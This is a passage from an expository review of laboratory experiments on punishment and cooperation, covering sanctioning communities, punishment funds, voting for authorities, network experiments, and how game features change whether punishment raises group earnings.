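In the first round, members of the sanctioning community earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed or punished. Free-riders in the sanction-free community earned the most, 49.7. In the second round more players copied them, which left less to exploit. From the fifth round onwards, players who contributed at least 15 tokens in the sanctioning community earned more than free-riders in the sanction-free one, and the free-riders began to move. In 80% of moves to the sanctioning community, the player contributed more than in the round before, and in 27%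 the player went from contributing nothing to contributing everything.

A few fines are enough to cause this change. In a community of 12, a player who withholds all 20 tokens gains about 17, and six tokens spent on fining that player take away 18. About 13% of all participants contributed heavily and punished low contributors in the first round, and they lost money by doing so.

Defenders of the group-competition account have argued that groups can compete by attracting migrants, as the sanctioning community did here without conquest. The imitation models do not predict the newcomers' behaviour. Newcomers would have earned most by contributing and leaving the fines to others, yet 63% punished as soon as they arrived. Throughout the last 20 rounds, about 42% of participants both contributed heavily and punished. Gürerk attributes this to conformity. Punishers also had little to gain by stopping,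 because in the last ten rounds heavy contributors who punished earned 98.7% as much as those who didn't. Thirty rounds are too few to tell whether such a small gap would eventually reduce the number of punishers.

In follow-up experiments, a community that allowed only fines did as well as the original one, while cooperation declined in a community that allowed only rewards. Participants who were told how earlier groups had fared were less reluctant to join the punishing community and lost less to fines early on.

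The original result came from 84 people in one laboratory. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment in seven European cities, with 144 people in each, using the same software and translated instructions. Unlike in the original experiment, more than half the participants in every city chose sanctions from the start. In the final round, the share ranged from 64% in Oxford to 97% in Zurich. Contributions were far higher with sanctions in every city, but earnings were not significantly higher in Oxford or Warsaw. Even with sanctions, participants in Valencia contributed an average of only 10.7 tokens in the final round.

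Lo Iacono and colleagues had to cancel sessions in New York, Santiago de Chile and Abu Dhabi because of the pandemic. Their results therefore do not show what would happen in places such as Athens or Muscat, where the option to punish did not raise contributions in the 16-city experiment.

### Peer punishment against a fund

The 2010 model of punishment funds predicts that peer punishers will prevail if the fund fines only defectors, and that pool punishers will prevail if it also fines contributors who don't pay into it. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) tested this with 20 groups of five in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*.

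In each round, a player could stay out and take €0.40, or join a game in which each contribution of €0.50 was multiplied by 3.1. Peer punishers paid €0.50 for each person they fined, while pool punishers paid a single €0.50 fee before they knew what anyone had contributed. Under both systems, the offender lost €1 for each punisher. After practising with both, the groups played 25 rounds, with second-order fines from the eleventh round.

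In the six groups that had only peer punishment, second-order fines made no significant difference, as the model predicts. But a majority of the group punished in only 27% of the last ten rounds, whereas in the model the population consists of peer punishers 94% of the time. The 27% figure may understate people's willingness to punish, because choosing to punish had no effect when nobody had defected.

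Another six groups had only the fund. They seldom paid into it when it fined only defectors. Once it also fined people for not paying into it, a majority paid into it in 83% of the last ten rounds and contributions rose, but average payoffs fell by about a third. If everyone contributes and pays the fee, each player earns €0.55, compared with €1.05 if everyone contributes and nobody pays for punishment.

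The remaining eight groups could use both systems. With second-order fines, a majority paid into the fund in 87.5% of the last ten rounds and peer punishment almost disappeared, as predicted. Without second-order fines, players used neither system very much, but they used the fund slightly more than peer punishment. The model predicts that peer punishment would be much more common than the fund in this case.

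Second-order fines always came after ten rounds without them, so experience could explain part of the change. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because groups with only peer punishment showed no similar shift at the same point. A more serious concern is that the fund was easy to sustain. A player who skipped the €0.50 fee lost €1 for every other person who paid, so one other payer was enough to make paying worthwhile. The instructions also called the fund "police", which may have made paying seem normal.

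### When the two systems form separate communities

In *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015) combined the choice between communities with the choice between peer and pool punishment. They divided 238 first-year students in Vienna into 18 groups of 12 to 14, which each played 50 rounds. Each round, students chose a game with no punishment, one with peer punishment or one with a punishment fund, or stayed out for a fixed income of 0.5 units. Contributions of 1 unit were tripled and went only to the other players in the same game.

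A peer punisher paid 0.5 to take 1 from each defector, and a pool punisher paid a fee of 0.5 into a fund that took 1 from every offender. In nine groups the fund fined only defectors, and in the other nine it also fined contributors who had not paid the fee. In the table, a group counts as settled if a majority of its members chose the same game in each of the last ten rounds.

| | Fund fines only defectors | Fund also fines non-payers |
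|---|---|---|
| Groups that settled on the fund | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Groups that did not settle | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Share choosing the fund, first and last round | 31%, 19% | 36%, 63% |
| Share choosing peer punishment, first and last round | 56%, 48% | 55%, 33% |
| Decisions to contribute, all rounds | 49% | 88% |

The students began with similar preferences under both versions of the fund but learned to make different choices. Those who joined the game with the lenient fund paid the fee in only 54 of 1,149 decisions, compared with 3,155 of 3,174 in the game with the strict fund.

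As predicted, the fund succeeded only with second-order fines, but peer punishment did not succeed in the way the model describes. Most students who chose the peer punishment game contributed without punishing anyone. Only 12% of decisions in that game were to punish when the alternative was the lenient fund, and 9% when it was the strict one. With the strict fund available, those who punished earned 3.78 units per round, including 3 that everybody received, while contributors who did not punish earned 4.77. Even so, two punishers are enough to make defecting unprofitable, because defecting saves 1 unit and each punisher takes 1 from the defector.

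Peer punishment also persisted in three groups where the model predicts that the strict fund will eventually win. One reason may be that the experiment was too short, since that takeover can be slow even in the model. Another is that the two kinds of punisher in Vienna played separate games, so pool punishers could not fine peer punishers, and the fund could attract people only through what they earned in its game.

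Average payoffs were almost the same under the two systems. Full cooperation yields 2 units with peer punishment and 1.5 with a fund, but free-riding reduced the actual average under peer punishment to 1.49, compared with 1.46 under the strict fund. The fund's running cost therefore left players only slightly worse off than they were under peer punishment.

Zhang and colleagues showed the students what every strategy had earned and gave them 15 seconds to choose, which encouraged imitation. Of 2,850 switches, 71% were to a strategy that had just earned more. The other 838 made up about 8% of all decisions to switch or stay. Some of these were probably deliberate, but if they resemble exploration in the models, the rate was well above the roughly 1% at which cooperation collapsed without second-order fines in the 2010 simulations. This could help explain why contributions declined with the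 lenient fund and held steady with the strict one.

Staying out played a smaller part than in the theory. With the strict fund available, students stayed out in only 0.4% of decisions. Most contributed from the first round, so they did not need an escape from universal defection. The experiment is a good test of which institution cooperative people settle on, but it provides little evidence about how a fund could arise among defectors.

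### Voting for the stricter fund

Participants in these contests did not choose whether the fund fined people for not paying. This choice matters because a lenient fund may undermine a strict one. In *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) let 125 biology students in Kiel make it.

The students played in groups of five. One person's tax was enough to establish the authority, and the amount each person paid depended on how many people paid. After ten practice rounds, every group spent ten rounds trying both versions. Contributions rose from 61% with the lenient authority to 97% with the strict one, and average payoffs rose from €0.63 to €0.86 per round. Second-order fines had reduced payoffs in the 2012 experiment, where everyone paid a full fee. The results probably differ because the tax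 was less of a burden here when everyone paid it.

For the last 15 rounds, each student in ten of the groups picked an authority every round and played with those who had picked the same one. The other 15 groups held a single majority vote that bound everyone until the end.

| Last 15 rounds | Moving each round | One binding vote |
|---|---|---|
| Groups initially favouring the strict authority | 2 of 10 | 12 of 15 |
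| Share of players under the strict authority | 36% | 80% |
| Average payoff per round | €0.64 | €0.86 |

All ten groups that chose by moving had earned more with the strict authority, yet most of their members initially avoided it. In questionnaires, students said they had hoped that everyone would play fair and make an authority unnecessary. None of these ten groups cooperated in all 15 rounds without paying taxes. With experience, the share choosing the strict authority rose from 20% in the first five rounds to 55% in the last five.

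Hilbe and colleagues call the difference a democracy premium. They suggest that a binding vote made students think further ahead, and that people accept limits more readily if the same limits bind others. The design can't separate these explanations, since the vote both lasted for 15 rounds and applied to the whole group. Moving also has a disadvantage in a group of five, because someone who moves to the strict community alone has nobody to cooperate with. A treatment in which each student made an individual choice that lasted 15 rounds would help show how much of the premium comes from voting.

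Their social learning model predicts that the strict authority should do better under either procedure. The strict authority did bring higher earnings, but the students who could move were slow to act on what they had experienced. Voters made better use of their experience, and in 14 of 15 groups the majority chose the version under which the group had earned more.

### Agreeing on a norm and electing a punisher

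The reluctance to join a punishing community may come partly from not knowing what its members will punish. Fehr and Williams (2018), in *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, tested this in Zurich with 128 participants in 11 groups, most of them of 12 people. At the start of each of 20 rounds, participants chose among four communities:

- no punishment
- ordinary peer punishment
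- peer punishment in which members first stated how much everyone should contribute, and saw the average
- punishment by one elected member, also with a stated norm, and with the cost of fines divided equally among all members

Hardly anyone ever chose ordinary peer punishment, the system that most earlier experiments had imposed. In the first round, 37% of participants chose no punishment, 36% chose peer punishment with a stated norm, and nearly all the rest chose the elected punisher. By the second round, about three quarters were in the two communities with a stated norm, whose members contributed about 90% of their tokens from the beginning and soon almost all of them. The community without punishment soon emptied.

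In the long run, about 55% of participants lived under an elected punisher and 45% under peer punishment with a norm. Most of the 11 groups strongly favoured one system. In four groups, everyone ended up with the elected punisher, and in six, at least two thirds chose peer punishment.

In another treatment, Fehr and Williams removed the norm statements. Peer punishment then produced less cooperation and lower earnings over the first 12 rounds, and the share of participants choosing it in the long run fell to about 30%. Removing the statements barely affected groups with elected punishers after the first three rounds. Earlier research had found that such non-binding statements do not increase cooperation when nobody can punish. They seem to work because people learn from them what will draw a fine.

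This fits the idea behind the model of coordinated punishment but does not test the model, because participants in Zurich stated a norm for contributions at no cost. In the model, people send costly signals that they are willing to punish.

Electing a punisher also avoids the trade-off between efficiency and stability in the 2010 model. The experiment automatically splits the cost of each fine among all members, so nobody can leave it to others and the second-order problem does not arise. Members pay nothing when there is no one to fine. In a community of 12, a fine that takes three tokens from its target costs each member a twelfth of a token.

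Cooperative people were among the first to join the communities with a stated norm. To find out how much this sorting mattered, Fehr and Williams assigned another 128 people to communities following the same pattern of moves. Elected punishers still produced high cooperation, but took considerably longer to do so.

How the punisher is chosen also matters. Fehr and Williams contrast their results with an experiment by Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), who gave one randomly chosen person permanent power to punish. A considerable share of these authorities fined people who had contributed more than average, and participants preferred peer punishment to these authorities. Elected punishers in Zurich hardly ever fined above-average contributors, probably because voters could see what candidates had contributed and could replace them every round.

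### Ready-made institutions

In all the experiments with a fund, fines were automatic and nobody could take a bribe, as in the standard fund model. Players also could not pay to fine contributors for contributing, or retaliate against those who had fined them. Zhang and colleagues left out these possibilities to compare idealised versions of both systems. Leaving out retaliation probably favours peer punishment, while leaving out corruption favours the fund, so it is hard to say which system benefits more.

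Second-order punishment was also one of the options participants were given. People who would not think of fining a neighbour for failing to punish may accept a rule that does so, and the votes in Kiel suggest that many will. But in a real community, someone has to propose the rule and persuade others to accept it before they have seen it work. The students in Vienna played 25 practice rounds, and those in Kiel had played under both authorities before they voted. Founders of real institutions seldom have such experience, and some participants' initial reluctance suggests that it matters.

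Small groups may make a fund look more effective than it would be in larger ones, because a handful of payers can deter anyone. The number of rounds is also a limit, because the model's figures are averages over many takeovers, and a majority that lasts through the final ten rounds of 25 or 50 may be temporary. Most participants were students at European universities, playing for a few cents or euros a round.

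## Experiments on networks and on imitation

In the lattice models, people always deal with the same neighbours and copy those who earn more. Punishers do well under these conditions because their clusters recover quickly when defectors invade. Experimenters can give participants fixed neighbours and check whether punishment then increases cooperation. They can also show participants what others earned and check whether they copy the highest earners. Copying matters because punishers usually earn less than people who leave the punishing to others.

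### Punishment on a ring

Li, Jusup and colleagues (2018), in *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments*, recruited 225 undergraduates at universities in Tianjin and Kunming, China. The students played 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma without knowing how long the game would last, and each played with two others in every round. In one treatment, the two partners changed at random each round. In another, the students formed a ring and always played with their two neighbors. The last treatment kept the ring and added punishment as a third move.

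Cooperating cost a player 1 and gave the partner 3, defecting earned the player 1 and took 1 from the partner, and punishing cost the player 1 and took 4 from the partner. Two cooperators therefore earned 2 each, and two defectors earned nothing. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 4 and the cooperator lost 2. In further sessions, each player had four fixed neighbours.

The table gives the median share of rounds in which players chose each move. Medians need not add up to 100%.

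| Partners | Can players punish? | Cooperate | Defect | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, new every round | No | 4% | 96% | – |
| Two, fixed | No | 38% | 62% | – |
| Two, fixed | Yes | 37% | 52% | 7% |
| Four, fixed | No | 9% | 91% | – |
| Four, fixed | Yes | 9% | 88% | 5% |

Fixed neighbours greatly increased cooperation, but punishment did not increase it further. Players mostly punished instead of defecting. Without punishment, cooperation on the ring rose slowly after the first ten rounds, but with punishment it declined until the game ended.

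The median player earned 1.52 per round on the ring without punishment and 0.58 with it. Players whose partners kept changing earned 0.62, so punishment eliminated the gain from having fixed neighbours. Even infrequent punishment can reduce earnings this much because each act of cooperation adds 2 to a pair's combined earnings, while each act of punishment removes 5. The median rates were 37% of rounds for cooperation and 7% for punishment, and at those rates punishment destroys nearly half of the earnings that cooperation creates.

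Li and colleagues suggest three reasons. Punishment is ambiguous, because a neighbour may take it as a wish to hurt rather than a demand to cooperate. Heavy losses may discourage players and make them careless. Punishment also weakens the link between cooperating and earning more, so players have less chance to learn that cooperation is profitable. When players had four neighbours and could punish, the more cooperative players earned less than the others.

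The first two reasons are guesses about motives, which the experiment did not measure. Cooperators were less likely to have cooperating neighbours when punishment was possible, which fits the idea of a mixed message but could have other causes. The third reason has more support with four neighbours than with two. With two, cooperative players still earned more, and the weakening of the link was not statistically significant.

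Another experiment suggests that more links between people can make punishment more wasteful. Shreedhar, Tavoni and Marchiori (2018), in *Monitoring and punishment networks in a common-pool resource dilemma*, had participants draw on a shared resource and varied who could observe and punish whom. Groups in which everyone could punish everyone else were the least efficient, because they punished more. In every network, participants fined people who took a lot, but antisocial punishment was more common in networks with many links and in those where people could punish each other.

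### How the game differs from the lattice models

Li and colleagues conclude that theorists have assumed people respond to punishment more rationally than they do. But the players in the lattice models do not reason at all, and they play a different game.

On the lattice, a punisher contributes, sees who defected and fines only those players. The Chinese students had to choose between cooperating and punishing before they knew what their neighbours would do in that round. A student who wanted to punish a defector had to wait until the next round and punish instead of cooperating. By then the neighbour might have started to cooperate.

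Punishment was also less powerful than the payoffs suggest. When a player punishes, the player loses 1 and the target loses 4. When a player defects, the player earns 1 and the target loses 1. Punishing instead of defecting therefore leaves the player 2 worse off and the target 3 worse off, so the target loses 1.5 for each unit the player gives up, rather than 4.

The missing strategy could matter at the end of a row of cooperators. The last cooperator earns 2 from the cooperator on one side and loses 2 to the defector on the other, for a total of 0. That defector earns 4 from the cooperator and nothing from the defector on its other side. If the cooperator could also pay 1 to take 4 from the defector, as a punisher on a lattice does, the cooperator would end at −1 and the defector at 0, which would cut the defector's lead from 4 to 1.

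By the same calculation, the defector at the end of each row earns more than the cooperator next to it, so defection would spread along the ring if players only copied neighbours who earned more. Yet the students cooperated far more on the ring than with changing partners, and those who cooperated more also earned more. This is probably because people who meet repeatedly can respond in kind to cooperation and defection. The treatment with changing partners removed both the network and these repeated encounters, so it cannot separate their effects. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to clusters of cooperators, but such clusters would also form if neighbours simply matched each other's moves.

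The effect of neighbourhood size fits earlier experiments, in which fixed neighbours promoted cooperation only if the benefit to each neighbour exceeded the total cost of cooperating with all of them. In this game, cooperating rather than defecting costs 2 per neighbour and gives each neighbour 4. With two neighbours, the total cost therefore equals the benefit to each, and with four it is twice that benefit.

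People may also punish differently in pairs and in groups. In *I Dare You to Punish Me* (2012), which allowed several rounds of punishment, participants seldom punished in a prisoner's dilemma but punished more in a public goods game. In the first round of punishment in the group game, contributors spent the most on fining defectors. In later rounds, fines no longer depended on who had contributed, and provocation mattered more. Most lattice models leave out this kind of retaliation, which seems a more serious problem than any assumption they make about rationality.

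The ring experiment is therefore good evidence that punishment does not always strengthen cooperation among fixed neighbours, but only weak evidence against the lattice prediction, because no player could both contribute and fine defectors in the same round. Li and colleagues also warn against generalising from a single set of payoffs, and suggest that punishment might work better with heavier fines or when the target cannot retaliate.

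### Whom do people copy?

When the students in Vienna changed strategy, they mostly switched to one that had just earned more. That is roughly what the models assume, but the design of the experiment encouraged them to do so.

*Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour* compared several explanations for how participants in an online social dilemma responded to information about others. The participants' contributions were more consistent with copying high earners than with copying prestigious people or the majority. There was also some evidence that participants cooperated less when they learned how much their peers were cooperating.

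*Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (2024) did not find this preference for high earners. Participants learned that either the majority or the top earner had behaved spitefully, neutrally or altruistically. Those who heard about spite were less altruistic than those who heard about altruism, but the source of the example made no difference. Participants may have taken either source's example as a hint about acceptable behaviour. If so, the models would need a different copying rule, because a habit shared by the majority could persist even if it reduced people's earnings.

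People can also learn from their own earnings without copying anyone. Most public goods experiments show players both what the others contributed and what they earned themselves, so contributions could decline because players are disappointed with free-riders or because they learn that keeping the money pays. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated these two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 people in Switzerland and found that learning from one's own payoffs mattered more. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) cites an analysis of 237 public goods games in which players were quicker to learn to defect when it was easier to see that defecting paid best.

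These studies measured contributions or generosity rather than punishment, so they bear on punishment only indirectly. If people adjust their behavior in response to payoffs, their own or others', punishment should decline faster the further punishers' earnings fall behind. This earnings gap varied widely in the experiments on choosing institutions. In the sanctioning community of Gürerk and colleagues, punishers eventually earned almost as much as other heavy contributors, and punishment persisted. In Vienna, with the strict fund available, peer punishers' earnings fell well behind, and few students punished others themselves.

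Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, studied how punishment passes from one group to the next. Each "generation" consisted of ten undergraduates who played an anonymous public goods game for ten rounds. They could write messages to each other and punish defection, and punishment had more effect when more of them joined in. In one experiment, each generation wrote advice that was read aloud to the next. In the other, some members stayed on to play with the newcomers.

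Groups learned over the generations to coordinate their punishment, but this depended strongly on the price of punishing, which ranged from nothing to five cents. People can therefore use instruction and example to pass on a habit of punishing, even when it costs them money. The dependence on price agrees with the models. The experiment does not show that copying high earners would produce the same result, because participants giving advice could explain why punishing was worthwhile for the group.

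### Winners who do not punish

Whether punishers earn less than others depends partly on what other moves they have. In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Anna Dreber, David Rand, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak had pairs of people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which punishment was a third move, as it later was on the ring. The option to punish increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the players who earned the most tended not to punish. Li and colleagues note that some players punished each other for several rounds in a row without becoming more cooperative.

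This does not prove that punishing caused the low earnings, because a player with an uncooperative partner has more reason to punish and would earn less anyway. But in a two-person game, a player can respond to a defector more cheaply by no longer cooperating, which affects only the defector. In a public goods game, a player who stops contributing also harms those who contribute, so a fine has an advantage that it lacks between two people.

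Punishers can also gain in ways that these games exclude. *Human cooperation based on punishment reputation* (2013) describes a helping game in which observers knew who had punished. Punishers received help more often, which fully made up for the cost of punishing. In such a setting, someone who copied high earners would have no reason to avoid punishing. The result depends on observers knowing who punished and having a chance to reward them.

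### Ten rounds and fifty

Short experiments may also make punishment look worse than it is. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds in *The long-run benefits of punishment* (2008). Groups that could punish earned clearly more than groups that could not in the 50-round games, but not in the 10-round games.

Fines are most frequent at the beginning, before players have learned what gets them fined. Once nearly everyone contributes, the threat costs little to maintain, and each further round helps make up for the early losses. The first Zurich experiment showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, contributions kept rising over 40 rounds when players could fine each other.

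A longer game helps a group only if punishment enforces behaviour that benefits the group. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) adapted the design of Gächter and colleagues so that contributions were wasteful for the group. Punishment helped to enforce these contributions too, as Boyd and Richerson had predicted in 1992, and in such cases more rounds increase the group's losses.

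These results conflicted on whether punishment is beneficial. The experiments differed in length, group size, payoffs and participants, and each varied only one or two of these features.

### Punishment in 360 versions of the game

In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, with 7,100 online participants. Groups had between 2 and 20 members and played between 1 and 30 rounds. The other features included the return on contributions, whether players could chat, whether they could reward each other, and how much a fine cost the punisher and took from the player punished. The team ran each version of the game with and without punishment, keeping everything else the same.

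The study's first stage covered 320 conditions, generally with one group in each, to look for patterns over as wide a range as possible. The second stage tested those patterns on 20 new pairs of games, with 8 to 12 groups in each condition.

To compare games with different returns, Alsobay and colleagues rescaled earnings so that 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything, in both cases without fines or rewards.

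| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Share contributed, first stage | 73% | 80% |
| Share contributed, second stage | 74% | 82% |
| Earnings, first stage | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Earnings, second stage | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Punishment thus increased contributions and reduced average earnings, although the drop in the second stage was small enough to be due to chance. Without fines or rewards, earnings on this scale would equal the share contributed, so contributions of 80% in the first stage would have given earnings of about 0.80. Leaving rewards aside, fines and the money spent imposing them reduced this by about 0.17, more than twice what the extra contributions added.

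The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages from game to game. In the second stage, punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 in the most favourable case, a gain of 29%, and lowered them from 0.72 to 0.40 in the least favourable, a loss of 44%. In the first stage, after Alsobay and colleagues had grouped similar conditions, the effect ranged from a gain of 43% to a loss of 44%.

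The highest and lowest of the 20 estimates probably exaggerate how much the true effects differ, because the extremes of a set of uncertain estimates are usually too far apart. By the study's estimate, only a little over a third of the variation between its measured effects reflects real differences between games, and the rest comes from the limited number of groups in each. There is still fairly strong evidence that the effect varies, because a statistical model built on the first stage could predict much of what happened in the second.

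The model used the features of each new game and the groups' earnings without punishment to predict their earnings with punishment. Its predictions explained 53% of the variation across the 20 new games, compared with 2% for the average forecast of 53 academics and 5% for that of 500 members of the public. None of the 553 people predicted better than the model.

To find out which features mattered, Alsobay and colleagues shuffled the values of one feature at a time among the new games and measured how much worse the predictions became.

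| Feature | Increase in prediction error | Effect on how well punishment works |
|---|---|---|
| Players can chat | 60% | Better |
| Money starts in the common pot, and players may withdraw it | 18% | Better if players can contribute any amount, worse if they must contribute all or nothing |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% | Longer games help only if players can chat |
| Players can reward each other | 4.6% | Better |

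Chat may help because players can agree on what deserves a fine and who will impose it. The experiment shows that the opportunity to talk mattered, but not what players had to say for it to help. This explanation fits the Zurich experiment of Fehr and Williams, in which peer punishment worked better when members first stated how much everyone should contribute. It also supports the idea behind coordinated punishment, that people do better when they can consult each other before acting.

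Seeing what others had earned weakened the benefit of longer games with chat, possibly because players noticed that those who did not punish were doing better, or because they could identify punishers and retaliate. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct. The first is the relevant one for models of imitation, since people cannot copy high earners without knowing who they are.

The size of a fine relative to its cost made almost no difference to the predictions, but in the evolutionary models small changes in fines or costs can decide which strategy survives. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that context may matter more than the design of the punishment, but also that their model may have missed a real effect. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because an experiment of at most 30 rounds measures how people respond to fines, whereas the evolutionary models simulate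 how strategies spread over thousands of rounds.

The study helps to reconcile the earlier results because it found both gains and losses from punishment within one pool of participants, using the same software and procedures. Two experiments can therefore produce opposite results about whether punishment is beneficial, and both can be correct, even if their participants are alike. No single average can settle the question, because the average depends on the mix of games sampled. The average loss in the first stage, for example, would have been a more favourable figure if the researchers had sampled longer games and more games with chat.

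Some results still conflict. Gächter and colleagues found that punishment paid off over 50 rounds even though players could not talk, whereas in the online study longer games did not help without chat. The online study's 30 rounds may have been too few. Another possible reason is that its participants contributed 73% of their money even without punishment, while strangers in the first Zurich experiment contributed less than a fifth. When people already contribute that much, punishment has less room to raise contributions, so its costs are harder to recover.

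Alsobay and colleagues also did not vary the population, so their model cannot predict how chat or longer games would affect punishment in places such as Athens or Muscat, where fines on cooperators were common. They did not test fixed networks or let strategies spread between groups. Their comparison does not cover the ring experiment either, because its players had to give up cooperating to punish.
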